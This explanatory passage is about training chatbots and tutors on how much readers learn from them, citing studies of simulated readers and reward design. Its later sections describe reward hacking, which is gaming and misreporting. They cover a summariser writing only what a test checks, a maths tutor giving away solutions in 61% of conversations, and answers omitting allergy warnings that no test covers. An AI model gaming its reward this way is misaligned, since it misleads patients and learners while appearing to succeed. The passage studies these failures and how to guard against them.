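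After this tuning, the simulated reader gave correct, wrong and "I do not know" answers in nearly the same overall proportions as the students. The match was partly built in, because the researchers had tuned it to those students' answers. Tuning removed most of the error in these proportions, but the correlation between the simulated reader's gains and the students' gains was only 0.26, so it still predicted poorly which texts people would learn more from.

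### Rewarding a model for what readers learn

Developers usually train chatbots on what raters prefer, but they could train them on how well readers do in a test. Testing real readers on every answer during training is too slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use a second model as the reader. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) trains a model to write explanations and gives it a higher reward when an explanation raises the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution. The reward is lower if a student model that had seen only the question would assign the explanation's steps a low probability.

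Soós and colleagues tested the idea on people. They had a model write several news articles about each of many studies, kept the articles from which their simulated reader learned something, and trained a small model on them. New readers answered 88.1% of questions correctly after reading the small model's articles, compared with 85.5% for a more elaborate system built on the same base model. The normalised gain was 0.78, compared with 0.72. The improvement is small, and the experiment doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because readers did not see articles from a model trained on unfiltered ones.

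A more realistic simulated reader might make the reward more useful. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on real students' records in chess, English writing and mathematics. In chess, a simulated player chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the role. The researchers then trained a chess tutor to help these simulated players, and human experts rated it as more accurate and more personal than a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

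Those experts were also proxies, and no learners took a test afterwards. Yang and colleagues also scored a simulated student on whether it found the right answer after guidance, not on whether the real student would have. A simulated student could get a high score by being easier to teach than any person.

### What a test can't protect against

A model trained to improve test results may learn to include only what the test checks. In *Less Is More* (2025), a model that shortens documents gets its main reward when another model, given the summary and a question, produces exactly the right answer. That works when the summary only has to answer one known question. But a chatbot trained this way on the question about lunch could get full marks for writing "Take the next capsule at three o'clock", and the patient would still not know what to do after dinner.

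In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to train a mathematics tutor without rewarding it for dictating answers. After a conversation about one problem, a simulated student attempts a different problem that needs the same method. The student can see its own side of the conversation but not what the tutor wrote. Even so, a tutor trained only on the student's success on the second problem gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Giving it away neither raised nor lowered the reward, so nothing in training discouraged the habit. The researchers had to add a penalty for giving away the solution or stating anything false, with another LLM as the judge.

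A model can also leave out facts that no test question covers. If the test asks only about meals, the model can make its reply shorter and easier by omitting the signs of an allergic reaction. Rewards based on readability can encourage the same kind of omission. *RephQA* (2025) rewards health answers for a Flesch-Kincaid grade close to 6 and a low share of professional terms, but warns that oversimplifying can remove qualifiers. A developer can draw the questions from a large pool that the model never sees in training and have an expert check separately that the reply includes every essential fact. Soós and colleagues tested what readers had learned from their articles and also asked people to rate the articles for accuracy and completeness.

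A reader can also understand a false statement perfectly. If a chatbot writes "Take one capsule with each meal" about a medicine that works less well with food, nearly every patient will understand the instruction, and the reply will get full marks on a test whose answer key was based on it. The key has to come from correct medical information, and someone who knows the medicine has to check the reply against that information. A doctor can do this without guessing how patients would understand the reply.
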